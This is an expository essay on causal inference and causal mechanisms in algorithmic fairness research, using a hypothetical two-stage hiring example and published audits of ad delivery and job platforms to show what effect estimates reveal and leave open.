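# Causal effects and causal mechanisms in algorithmic fairness research

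## Causes, effects and mechanisms: the basic terms

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether computer systems that score, rank or sort people treat them fairly. Much of the work starts from a disparity, which is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Suppose an employer hires in two stages. A software filter reads every application and passes some to recruiters, who choose whom to interview. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and 200 of the men and 120 of the women get an interview, a disparity of eight percentage points. One question is whether being a woman made a difference to an applicant's chances, and another is what process produced the difference. Evidence that answers the first question may leave the second unanswered.

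Sex, like race, is a protected attribute, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. A system can produce disparities even when the attribute is not one of its inputs. COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, does not take race as an input. Yet in 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By a different measure, the tool treated the groups equally, since Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* credits the controversy over COMPAS with starting the field's literature.

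Both measures are associations between groups, scores and outcomes, and neither explains why the groups' rates differ. A commentary, *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), argues that association-based measures cannot uncover the mechanisms behind unfairness even with unlimited data. In the employer's case, a million more applications would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not show what caused it.

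### Causal effects and confounding

A causal relation holds between two variables if changing one would change the other, and a causal effect is the size of that change. "Changing" here means an intervention, in which someone deliberately changes one part of a system and lets the rest respond. In the hiring example, the easiest thing to change is the name on the form, so the treatment here is a woman's name in place of a man's on an otherwise identical application. This differs from changing the applicant's sex. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, argued that schooling can be a cause of a test score but a student's race or gender cannot, because a cause must be something each person could have been exposed to or not.

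Holland's article sets out the potential outcomes model, which he credits to Donald Rubin. Each application has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if the application would lead to an interview under a woman's name and 0 if it would not; Y(0) is the same for a man's name. The effect of the name on that one application is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, since the form goes in under one name and the other outcome never happens. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. (Sending the form in twice helps only if one assumes that the first reading has no influence on the second.)

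Statisticians get round the problem by giving up on the single application and estimating an average over all of them:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

E stands for the average. The right-hand side is useful because some applications can provide information about the first average and others about the second. But different effects on individual applications can produce the same average. A value of −0.08 could mean that the woman's name causes 80 in every thousand applications to lose an interview and helps none. It could also mean that 200 lose an interview and 120 others gain one.

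Comparing the women's forms with the men's forms as they arrived does not, in general, give this average. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a doctor who gives one of two treatments mainly to sicker patients. That treatment will look worse even if the two are equally good. This is confounding: something that influences who gets the treatment also influences the outcome, and the plain comparison mixes the two. In the hiring case, the applicants' different careers might put a woman's name and fewer years of experience on the same form. The observed gap then splits into two parts:

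observed gap = effect of the name on the women's applications + (E[Y(0)] for the women's applications − E[Y(0)] for the men's)

Suppose the thousand women's applications would have led to 150 interviews if they had been sent under men's names. Then the name accounts for three of the eight points (15 per cent down to 12), and everything else about the applications accounts for the other five (20 down to 15). Holland derives the formula for the case in which a treatment changes every outcome by the same amount, but the arithmetic also holds when the effect varies, as long as one averages it over the women's applications only.

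Nobody can observe the 150, but a randomised experiment removes the need to. If a coin toss decides which name goes on which form, the two sets of forms differ only by chance in experience and everything else besides the name, and the term in brackets shrinks towards zero as the number of forms grows. Without randomisation, researchers have to measure whatever correlates with the name and adjust for it. *Causal Humility* (2026) lists unobserved confounders among the standing uncertainties of causal work on fairness.

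### Structural causal models

Potential outcomes can be defined without saying anything about what lies between the name and the interview. A structural causal model fills some of that in. In this framework, which owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and of unmeasured factors, and a diagram shows the direct causes as arrows. Write N for the name (1 for a woman's, 0 for a man's), F for the filter (1 if it passes the form on) and Y for the interview. The diagram has three arrows:

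```
N → F → Y
N → Y
```

Now suppose that the employer does put names on forms at random, a thousand of each, and again finds interview rates of 20 and 12 per cent. These equations would give that result:

```
N = U_N   (a coin toss)
F = 1 if U_F ≤ 0.40 − 0.10 × N, otherwise 0
Y = 1 if F = 1 and U_Y ≤ 0.50 − 0.10 × N, otherwise 0
```

U_F stands for everything else about an application that matters to the filter, and U_Y for everything else that matters to the recruiters. Both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, independent of each other and of the name. The filter passes 40 per cent of the forms with men's names and 30 per cent of those with women's. Recruiters then pick 50 per cent of the forms they see with men's names and 40 per cent of those with women's, so the overall selection rates are 20 per cent (0.40 × 0.50) for men's names and 12 per cent (0.30 × 0.40) for women's. The coin toss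 rules out confounding, which in this model would be a link between N and the U terms.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Setting F = 1 for every form switches the filter off, and the interview rates become 50 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. The gap widens from eight to ten points, even though the women's rate rises from three fifths of the men's to four fifths. But this calculation assumes that the recruiters choose exactly as before, even though they receive 2,000 forms instead of 700 and end up with 900 people to interview, which no real employer would accept. Dawid and Musio point out that any inference from a system left alone to the same system under intervention needs some assumption about what stays the same, and that data can rarely test that assumption in practice.

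The arrows are also assumptions. *Causal Humility* compares different procedures for inferring arrows from the same data, and finds that pathways that matter for fairness are visible, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure.

### Dependence and production

All of this treats a cause as something that makes a difference. In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which means that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, which means that the cause helps to bring the effect about, typically through an unbroken chain of events.

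Dependence and production usually coincide, so Hall is not surprised that the distinction went unnoticed, but his examples show that each can occur without the other. In one, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. In another, Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy fighter that would have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot does not help produce it, because it happened hundreds of miles from Suzy and had no physical effect on her.

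Hiring has cases of production without dependence and of dependence without production. Suppose the filter rejects an application that the recruiters would have turned down anyway. The filter's rejection ended the application, but removing the filter would not have got the applicant an interview. A technician who stops a fault from wiping the server is a cause of the next day's interviews only in the sense that they depend on the repair. Omissions are also causes only in this sense, since on Hall's account a failure to act cannot produce anything. A recruiter who never opens a file is a cause of the missing interview because opening it would have led to one.

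Hall concedes that production seems the more central notion, but he thinks it goes too far to deny that dependence is a kind of causation, partly because dependence is so important in explanation and decisions. Someone deciding whether to scrap the filter, for example, wants to know what depends on it. Philosophers have not settled on one analysis of causation. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main accounts, including those based on laws of nature, interventions and mechanisms, and concludes that none completely reduces causation to something else, though several identify useful concepts.

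The sociologist John Goldthorpe (1998), in *Causation, Statistics and Sociology*, arrived at a related division by looking at how researchers work. He distinguishes three senses of causation:

- **Robust dependence:** X causes Y if the association between them survives when the analyst controls for other variables.
- **Consequential manipulation:** X causes Y if intervening on X systematically changes Y, with the experiment as the model.
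- **Generative process:** X causes Y through a process in time and space, at a finer level than the data under analysis, that creates the association.

In *Perspectives on Causality*, Manzo and Sage (2024) apply Hall's distinction between dependence and production. They classify robust dependence and consequential manipulation as forms of dependence, and generative process as a form of production.

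Goldthorpe gives an example close to the hiring case. People with more education get better jobs. Even if this association held under every control, he would find it odd to say that education causes the job, because people get jobs when employers offer them. The statistics would fit several explanations. Education might supply skills that employers pay for, employers might treat it as a sign of an applicant's character or background, or they might use credentials simply to reduce the number of applicants.

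A statement can cite the right cause without explaining the effect, because an explanation must also give the mechanism, or at least suggest one. For example, "She got no interview because the form had a woman's name on it" could be true because a filter trained on past hires had learned to mark down women's names, or because a recruiter assumed that women would soon leave.

As a working definition, a mechanism is the parts, activities and organisation that together produce an effect. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) adopts a similar minimal definition from the philosopher Stuart Glennan, but researchers in the dependence tradition often use the word for any variable that lies between a treatment and an outcome. At the invented employer, the parts include the filter and the recruiters, the activities are scoring and choosing, and the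 organisation includes the recruiters' seeing only what the filter lets through. A simulation is a computer program that runs such parts forward under stated rules to see what outcome results. In an agent-based model, the parts are many individuals who interact. If the program yields 20 and 12 per cent, its rules are one way the disparity could arise, but this doesn't show that the real recruiters follow them.

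### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Researchers can start from a cause and ask what it does, or start from an outcome and ask what led to it. Holland confined himself to the effects of causes, on the ground that statistics is about measurement and effects are what it can measure. He set aside the causes of a given effect and the details of mechanisms. Goldthorpe accepts that this approach is more rigorous but thinks it narrows the problem, since sociologists usually begin with a regularity that needs explaining. *Causality and Statistical Learning*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that questions about why something happened are often more interesting and motivate much of social science, while questions about what an intervention would do are more limited but easier to answer.

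Dawid and Musio use "causes of effects" more narrowly, for a single case. Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not shown that the three lower doses can cause diabetes, left the question open for the highest dose, and found no proof of causation in the individual cases put before it. The individual question is hard because, even if everyone agrees that a woman took the drug and developed diabetes, they still do not know whether the drug caused it.

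The hiring experiment shows that even good data on the effects of causes can leave a wide range of answers to the individual question. Of a thousand forms with women's names, 880 led to no interview. Under men's names, about 200 of the thousand would have led to one. All 200 could be among the 880, if no form would get an interview under both names. At least 80 must be, because only 120 forms got an interview under women's names. So the probability that a particular rejected applicant would have got an interview under a man's name is between 9 and 23 per cent, and running the same experiment on more forms will not narrow the range. The equations given earlier imply the lower figure, because in them a woman's name can only raise the bar, but other equations imply the higher figure with the same interview rates. Dawid and Musio show that measuring further variables can narrow such a range,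 though generally not to a single value.

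## What an effect estimate shows and what it leaves open

The hiring experiment, in which a coin toss decides the name on each form, is an audit experiment. Researchers randomly vary one feature of the inputs they send to a system and compare the outputs. They don't need access to the system's code, so outsiders can audit commercial software whose owners keep its workings secret.

### An audit experiment, step by step

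Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, audited Google's advertising with AdFisher, a program that runs web browsers as if each belonged to a different person. One experiment, from May 2014, concerned the gender that users can set on Google's Ad Settings page:

1. AdFisher opened ten fresh browsers at once on one machine, with no history or cookies.
2. It picked five at random and set their gender to female, and set the other five to male.
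3. All ten visited the 100 top-ranked employment websites, so that they resembled people looking for work.
4. They then loaded the *Times of India* website repeatedly and recorded the text adverts that Google supplied.
5. AdFisher ran 100 such batches and collected 43,393 adverts.

The researchers randomised the gender setting and compared adverts only within batches, because the adverts on offer change over time. They used a machine-learning program to choose which adverts to count. It looked for a pattern that predicted the setting in the adverts shown to 900 simulated users, then guessed the setting of the remaining 100. It got 93 per cent right, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. To test whether chance could explain that score, the researchers shuffled the labels "female" and "male" within batches a million times. The shuffled labels almost never gave a score as high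 (the adjusted p-value was below 0.00005). Most of the pattern came from two adverts for a service that coaches executives for jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male users and 318 times to the female users.

This is firm evidence of an effect on one news site in one month. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, Google showed the two adverts only 48 times, all to male users, which was too few for statistical significance. Four of the five gender experiments were inconclusive. The method can detect an effect but cannot prove that there is none, so these inconclusive results do not show equal treatment. Datta and colleagues also acknowledge that a gender setting is only a stand-in for a person's sex.

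The hiring audit estimates an effect of eight percentage points, give or take about three for chance. This estimate assumes no interference, meaning that the outcome of each application depends on the name on that application and not on the names on the others. Writing Y(1) and Y(0) for a single application relies on this assumption, and assigning names at random does not guarantee it.

Hiring can easily violate the assumption that one applicant's result doesn't depend on the names on other forms, because interviews are scarce. Suppose an employer always interviews exactly 320 of 2,000 applicants, and its recruiters favour men's names when they see both kinds. An audit with 1,000 forms of each kind finds 200 interviews for men's names and 120 for women's, a gap of eight percentage points. If all 2,000 forms had women's names, the employer would still interview 320 people, or 16 per cent,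 the same as if they all had men's names. So the effect of changing all the names at once is zero. The eight-point gap is still real, since a form with a woman's name does worse when it competes with forms that have men's names, but it describes that particular mixture of forms. An auditor who adds a few test forms to thousands of others mostly avoids this problem, because the test forms seldom compete with each other. The result then describes what a different name would do for one more applicant.

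Simulated users also interfere with each other, because they draw on the same advertisers' budgets, and an advert shown to one may leave less money for the next. Datta and colleagues therefore tested for significance by shuffling labels. If the gender setting makes no difference to anybody's adverts, shuffling the labels changes nothing, however much the users compete. The test can show that the setting matters, but it doesn't let us use the difference between 1,852 and 318 to predict what would happen if every user switched to female.

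### One gap, two possible employers

In a hypothetical audit with no interference or other flaws, names are randomly assigned to 2,000 forms, half typical of group A and half typical of group B. The employer offers interviews for 30 per cent of the group A forms and 20 per cent of the group B forms. At least two different kinds of employer could produce that result.

In world 1, the software filter marks down forms with B names. It passes 60 per cent of the A forms and 40 per cent of the B forms, and the recruiters, who ignore names, choose half of the forms they see from each group. In world 2, the filter doesn't use names and passes 60 per cent of both groups, but the recruiters choose 50 per cent of the A forms they see and only 33.3 per cent of the B forms. As in the earlier equations, the filter's criteria are unrelated to the recruiters' criteria.

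The obvious remedies are to hide the names from the filter or from the recruiters. Suppose the employer keeps the total number of interviews at 500 either way.

| | Interview rates now (A / B) | Names hidden from the filter | Names hidden from the recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: the filter marks down B names | 30% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 30% / 20% |
| World 2: the recruiters mark down B names | 30% / 20% | 30% / 20% | 25% / 25% |

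Buying a name-blind filter in response to the audit would close the gap in world 1 but have no effect in world 2, and a larger audit would not help an employer decide whether to buy one.

Counting the forms that leave the filter would show which world we are in, without a theory or a simulation. In world 1, 600 A forms and 400 B forms leave the filter, and in world 2, 600 of each do. Counting can resolve many puzzles about mechanisms, and it is the right thing to do where the employer keeps the records.

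There is a catch at the second stage, however. The names were random when the forms entered the filter, so comparing its pass rates is as sound as comparing interview rates. The forms that reach the recruiters are no longer a random set. Suppose that the filter in fact ranks forms by experience and sets a higher bar for B names. The B forms that get through will then have more experience on average than the A forms, and recruiters who value experience but still choose half of each are holding B applicants to a tougher standard. Equal rates at that stage would hide a bias. Auditors could check by sending some forms straight to the recruiters, again with random names. (Dividing an effect between routes is the subject of work on path-specific effects, the parts of an effect that travel along chosen arrows of a causal diagram.)

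The employer could also know the stage without knowing what happens there. A filter might mark down B names because it learned to from past hires, in which case the employer would have to retrain it, or because somebody wrote a bad rule, which the employer would have to delete.

Often nobody has recorded the middle stage. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue and choose candidates from the results to recommend to employers. The study was observational and used records of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But the analysts shortlisted 7.43 per cent of the women and 9.45 per cent of the men for jobs paying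 between €15,000 and €24,000, and 9.00 per cent of the women and 11.87 per cent of the men for full-time jobs.

Those gaps could come from TalentClue or from the analysts, much as in worlds 1 and 2. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency has no record of when they did so or which profiles each search left out, and the vendor keeps its ranking method secret. The data also lack candidates' qualifications and experience, so the gaps could also reflect job-relevant differences between the men and women. Galdón-Clavell concludes that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. The same problem affects the audit's starkest finding, that people of 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force but were absent from the data. They may never have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have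 excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

### Why fewer women saw a job advert

Research on job adverts is a real example of moving from an effect to an explanation. Datta and colleagues had shown that the gender setting changed the adverts, but they could not determine whether Google, the advertiser or an interaction between them caused the change. The advertiser, a coaching service, might have asked Google to show its adverts to men. It might have targeted a trait that correlates with being a man, which would bypass any safeguard Google had. Or Google's software might have learned that men were more likely to click. The researchers would blame different parties in these cases, and they doubted that outsiders could ever find out which had happened.

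Their other experiments had the same limit. Simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse saw 3,309 adverts for a rehabilitation centre, and a control group saw none. Google might have inferred that the users had a drug problem, but the researchers suspected that the centre was advertising to past visitors, because its own website was among those the users had visited.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, set out to explain a disparity of this kind. They placed an advert that read "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) on Facebook in 191 countries, and asked for it to be shown to both men and women over 18. They offered at most 20 cents a click, and raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where the advert was reaching too few people. They call the study a field test rather than a field experiment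 because they randomised nothing. Facebook showed the advert about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28 per cent more often to men. Among people aged 35 to 44, it showed the advert 45 per cent more often to men.

Facebook auctions each advertising slot, and the winner depends on each advertiser's bid and a score for how likely the user is to respond. One explanation, then, is that women respond less and Facebook's software predicts this. Lambrecht and Tucker rejected this explanation because women who saw the advert clicked more often than men did, at 0.167 per cent of showings against 0.131 per cent. But this evidence is limited because it covers only the women Facebook showed the advert to. If the software selected the most interested women and was less selective about men, the women who saw the advert would click more even if women were less interested overall.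 Some separate support for rejecting the explanation comes from a small survey in which 75 men and 77 women in the United States rated themselves about equally likely to click.

Another possible explanation, that fewer women were on Facebook to see the ad, seems unlikely. Women made up 54 per cent of Facebook's American users and were more active than men. Facebook's planning tool also counted 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

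Lambrecht and Tucker also tested whether the software had learned local prejudice, in which case the gap should be wider where women have fewer opportunities. They compared countries on women's employment, women's schooling, a World Bank index of equality, and national income. None of these was significantly related to how many more men than women the advert reached. The test is fairly crude, because the equality index covered only 42 countries and they counted countries with missing data as not above the median. When they repeated the analysis for the number of times the advert was shown, two of the five comparisons were significant, in opposite directions.

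The remaining explanation was price. Shops bid more to reach women, particularly young women, so a careers website that offers the same maximum for everyone will lose more of the auctions for women. The website paid about 12 cents a click for either sex, as one would expect if it had lost the expensive auctions. Because the prices it paid could not show what those lost auctions would have cost, Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers for each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about five cents higher for women than for men. The difference was greatest between the ages of 25 and 44, roughly where the gap between men and women in who was shown the advert was widest. Data from an online retailer suggested that women cost more to reach because they were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart after clicking on an advert.

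This is a mechanism in the sense of parts, activities and organisation. The shops and the careers website bid, and the auction makes them compete for the same slots. Women can see fewer science adverts without anyone involved intending it or even knowing about it. Lambrecht and Tucker identified this mechanism by listing the possible explanations and checking what each implied, without using a simulation. They call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not see the other advertisers' bids or how the algorithm worked.

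Ruling out other explanations also supports the remaining one only to the extent that the list of alternatives is complete. Lambrecht and Tucker considered whether Facebook had correctly predicted that women would not click, but not whether it had wrongly predicted this from the picture or the wording before anyone had responded. Women's actual clicks cannot rule out a wrong prediction, because they would only show that it was mistaken. With about three clicks per age-and-sex group in each country, the software would also have had little to learn from. When Lambrecht and Tucker placed similar adverts on Google's network, Instagram and Twitter, men again saw more of them. On Instagram, only about one showing in seven went to a woman, but women there clicked less and cost more to advertise to, so either difference could explain the gap.

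### Testing the explanations by experiment

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested Lambrecht and Tucker's price explanation. If women are more expensive to reach than men, an advertiser with a small budget should reach mostly men, and a larger budget should reach more women. They ran the same advert to the same target audience on Facebook with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up over 55 per cent of the people it reached at very low budgets and under 45 per cent at high ones. Since only the budget had changed, it must have caused the difference. The experiment could have contradicted the price explanation, but the results supported it.

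The same researchers then kept spending constant, changed the advert, and found a second mechanism. With identical targeting, adverts about bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80 per cent male, and adverts about cosmetics one over 90 per cent female. The picture alone could change which gender mostly saw an advert. An advert with a headline and text aimed at men but a picture aimed at women went mainly to women.

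Facebook's users could still have caused this skew. If men click on bodybuilding adverts, the software will soon show men more of them. So Ali and colleagues made the pictures more than 98 per cent transparent. People saw only a blank white square, but a computer could still read the image data in the file. Facebook still delivered the "male" and "female" squares to significantly different audiences. People couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, which suggests that an automated judgement of the image skewed delivery from the start.

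Real job adverts also reached skewed audiences. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber-industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, those for supermarket cashier jobs an audience that was 85 per cent female, and those for taxi jobs an audience that was 75 per cent Black, although all the adverts had the same target audience. Price and prediction can therefore both affect who sees adverts on the same platform, and evidence for one does not rule out the other.

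A platform could still reply that its software was selecting for qualifications, and that more men than women have experience of, for example, lumber work. US law allows advertisers to prefer people with qualifications that a job requires. To address this reply, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements at employers with different workforces. Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but 98 per cent of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. Nvidia and Netflix both wanted software engineers, and a car dealer and a jeweller both wanted sales staff. Each pair of adverts ran at the same time, to the same audience, with neutral wording and pictures. The same people were qualified for both jobs in a pair, and rival advertisers' bids for women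 affected both adverts equally.

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook runs, the employer with more women on its staff (or in its industry) reached a significantly larger share of women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant difference, and the ninth showed a difference just over the significance threshold, in the unexpected direction. The LinkedIn test was less precise because LinkedIn does not report the sex of the people reached. The researchers had to infer it from people's counties, which LinkedIn left out for 31 to 43 per cent of those reached.

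Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's instructions caused the skew. They had asked Facebook for "conversions", which meant it looked for people likely to act on the advert. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the differences shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant difference. Asking for conversions therefore adds to the skew but doesn't account for all of it.

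The paired design rules out qualifications, competitors' bids and the hours at which men and women are online as explanations for the difference between two adverts. It does not show how Facebook's software came to link Domino's with men. The software may have learned this from who clicked on earlier adverts or from other data that reflect the existing workforce. The control for qualifications depends on the two jobs being similar, because the researchers had no information about individual users.

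### What each explanation recommends

Each explanation for a skewed audience calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser excludes women | Restrict targeting by sex | Skew occurs even when the advertiser targets both sexes equally |
| Other advertisers bid more for women | Set aside a separate budget for reaching women, or spend more overall | Lambrecht and Tucker: recommended bids; Ali and colleagues: budget experiment |
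| The platform predicts interest from the advert's content | Change the prediction, or the picture | Ali and colleagues: transparent images |
| The advertiser asks for people likely to act | Ask for the widest reach | Imana and colleagues: skew shrinks but remains |
| Women in the audience are less often qualified | Training or recruitment, not a change to the platform | Imana and colleagues: cannot explain the skew between paired adverts |

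A remedy aimed at the wrong mechanism can make things worse. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so they could pay more to reach women. Facebook refused the advert because it did not allow employment adverts to exclude either sex. The rule made sense as protection against advertisers who wanted only men, but it also stopped advertisers from correcting an imbalance that the auction had created. Lambrecht and Tucker doubt that publishing the algorithm would have helped, since readers would have seen only code meant to keep advertisers' costs down.

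A platform can correct skewed advert delivery without knowing what caused the skew, by monitoring who sees an advert and adjusting delivery until the audience is balanced. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that platforms offer this as an option. The platform has to know, or guess, which group each user belongs to. *Into the Unknown* (2026) addresses how to correct skewed delivery when some of that information is missing.

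A balanced audience may also cost more, depending on the mechanism behind the skew. If shops competing for women's attention have pushed up the price of showing them adverts, someone has to pay that higher price, and a careers website with a fixed budget will reach fewer people in total. If the skew comes from a mistaken prediction, the platform can correct the prediction without anyone having to outbid the shops. Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed in a 2022 settlement with the US government to change its advertising technology. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) is the first outside audit of how Meta's corrective system affects real adverts for opportunities such as jobs, and it uses paired adverts to examine both what they cost and who sees them.

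## What a mechanism is and whether research needs one

Researchers who agree that explaining a disparity requires a mechanism may still mean different things by "mechanism". According to *Deconstructing Explanation by Mechanism*, three reviews of the literature counted 24, 14 and 9 definitions. Many of these overlap, and most would apply to roughly the same things at the employer with the filter and the recruiters. But they differ on whether a particular diagram, equation or simulation explains the gap in interviews or only redescribes it.

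### The main definitions, applied to hiring

The definition of a mechanism that philosophers quote most comes from the study of biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In one of its examples, a nerve cell releases molecules that drift across a gap and bind to the next cell, changing its voltage. The cells and molecules are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. The organisation includes the order and speed of these steps and the position of the cells, which have to be close enough for the molecules to cross.

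On this view, the hiring diagram N → F → Y (name, filter, interview) only outlines an explanation. A full explanation describes the activities that the arrows stand for. The arrow from name to filter might stand for software that splits the form into words, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and compares the total with a cutoff. The arrow from filter to interview might stand for recruiters opening the forms, comparing them and sending invitations. If nobody can say what activity an arrow represents, Machamer and colleagues count that as a gap in the explanation, even if the arrow's strength has been measured precisely.

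Machamer and colleagues also require a mechanism to work in the same way always or for the most part. Stuart Glennan's minimal definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes as broadly adopted, requires only organised parts and activities. Suppose a recruiter ran out of time one spring and invited the first 40 people on a list that happened to begin with men. Glennan's definition counts this as a mechanism for the resulting gap between men and women in invitations, even if nothing like it happens again.

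Glennan also insists that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, which determines what belongs in it. For example, the interview budget is part of the mechanism that sets how many people get interviews, but it is part of the mechanism for the gap between men and women only if a different budget would change the gap.

In the social sciences, the idea of a mechanism served mainly as a criticism of existing methods. Ylikoski's *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms* sets out the general features of a mechanism that he and the sociologist Peter Hedström had described in *Causal Mechanisms in the Social Sciences* (2010). Like Glennan, they say that a mechanism has a structure and is a mechanism for some effect. They add that mechanisms form a hierarchy, in which one field takes for granted the parts that another field explains. A labour economist might treat whole employers as the parts. The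 personnel office would start with the filter and the recruiters, and a psychologist would start with the steps in one recruiter's judgement. Ylikoski argues that none of these levels is the right one for every explanation. He also lets researchers leave out anything that makes no difference to the effect, so a good account of the hiring gap can be short.

Craver and another philosopher, David Kaplan, proposed a test for models. They wrote it for neuroscience, but it applies just as well to this equation:

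```
Y = 1 if U ≤ 0.20 − 0.08 × N, otherwise 0
```

If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation gives interview rates of 20 per cent for men's names and 12 per cent for women's, the same rates as in the employer's experiment. Kaplan and Craver require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to parts, activities or other features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations between those parts. The single equation doesn't meet this requirement because it has no variables for the filter or the recruiters.

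A model with two stages can also fail the test. Suppose that in the model the filter passes 40 per cent of men's and women's forms alike, and recruiters then choose 50 per cent of the remaining men and 30 per cent of the remaining women. This model also gives overall rates of 20 per cent for men and 12 per cent for women, but it is wrong about an employer whose filter passes fewer women. The test requires only that the model contain some information about the real parts, not every detail.

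Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, defines mechanisms by how they respond to intervention. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but moving its needle does not start one, so the barometer does not produce the storm. In Woodward's account, the behaviour of each part of a mechanism must follow a relation that continues to hold under at least some interventions. It must also be possible in principle to change one part's relation without changing the others', a property he calls modularity. In his example of a block sliding down a ramp, greasing the ramp changes the friction but not the pull of gravity. A model of the mechanism must show how changing a part would change the overall result.

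The hiring equations are modular, because one can switch off the filter without changing the recruiters' equation. Real recruiters, however, may respond to a change in the filter. If they treat a pass from the filter as a sign of quality, lowering the filter's bar makes a pass weaker evidence, and they may start to judge the forms more strictly. Woodward takes this kind of change as a sign that somebody has divided the mechanism into the wrong parts. Adding the recruiters' beliefs about the filter as another part might fix this.

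Some philosophers doubt that such repairs are always possible or necessary. Cartwright, in *Modularity*, maintains that there can be causation without modularity. (Whether race or sex can be changed without changing what goes with them is a separate dispute.) *Woodward on mechanisms*, a post on the philosopher Daniel Little's blog, objects that typical social mechanisms, such as free-riding, have only one step and many exceptions. The point about exceptions seems too strong, because Woodward allows a relation to have exceptions as long as it holds under some interventions. But if a mechanism has only one step, it has no separate parts for modularity to apply to.

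Researchers who think of causation as dependence often use a less demanding definition. Manzo and Sage (2021), in *Causality*, quote Knight and Winship, who define a mechanism as a causal relationship with "one or more intervening variables between a treatment and an outcome". At the employer, F alone would be enough of an intervening variable, although it records only a yes or a no for each form. The recruiters' own reaction to names, which the diagram shows as a direct arrow from N to Y, would have no mechanism until somebody found an intervening variable, such as a rating that recruiters give before they decide. Some users of causal models go further and call each equation a mechanism.

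### Whether a mechanism is only more causes

A sceptic could reply that all these definitions just describe more causes and effects in finer detail. The name affects the filter, and the filter affects the interview. If people need to see a mechanism before they believe that names affect interviews, they should also need to see one before they believe that names affect the filter.

Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, develops this into two regress problems. The first concerns what Kincaid calls horizontal mechanisms, which lie between the cause and the effect. If a claim that A causes B needs an intermediate M, then "A causes M" and "M causes B" are also causal claims, and each needs its own intermediate. An auditor would have to go from the name to the word weights, from the weights to the total score, and so on without end. The second concerns vertical mechanisms, the smaller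 parts that make up a thing, as code makes up the filter. A demand for these has no obvious stopping point either, and Kincaid remarks that it threatens to make quantum mechanics essential to macroeconomics.

The other problem concerns evidence. Kincaid objects to treating "mechanistic evidence" as a separate kind that does not rely on correlations. To find out whether the filter marks down women's names, an auditor would count how many forms with randomly assigned names pass it, the same method that showed the overall effect. Anyone who distrusts this method for the overall effect has no reason to trust it for the filter. Evidence about the recruiters is usually worse, because the names on the forms that reach them are no longer random. An employer who refuses to accept the overall effect until every step is known may therefore be making a well-supported finding depend on weaker evidence.

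Defenders of mechanisms answer that the chain of mechanisms stops somewhere. In Ylikoski's account, each field takes some parts as given, which another field can study. Kincaid agrees that researchers find reasons to stop, but points out that the reasons depend on the case. This variation is enough to defeat a universal rule against accepting causes without mechanisms, but it doesn't undermine the search for explanations. Someone deciding whether to retrain the filter can stop at the word weights and leave the computer chip to engineers.

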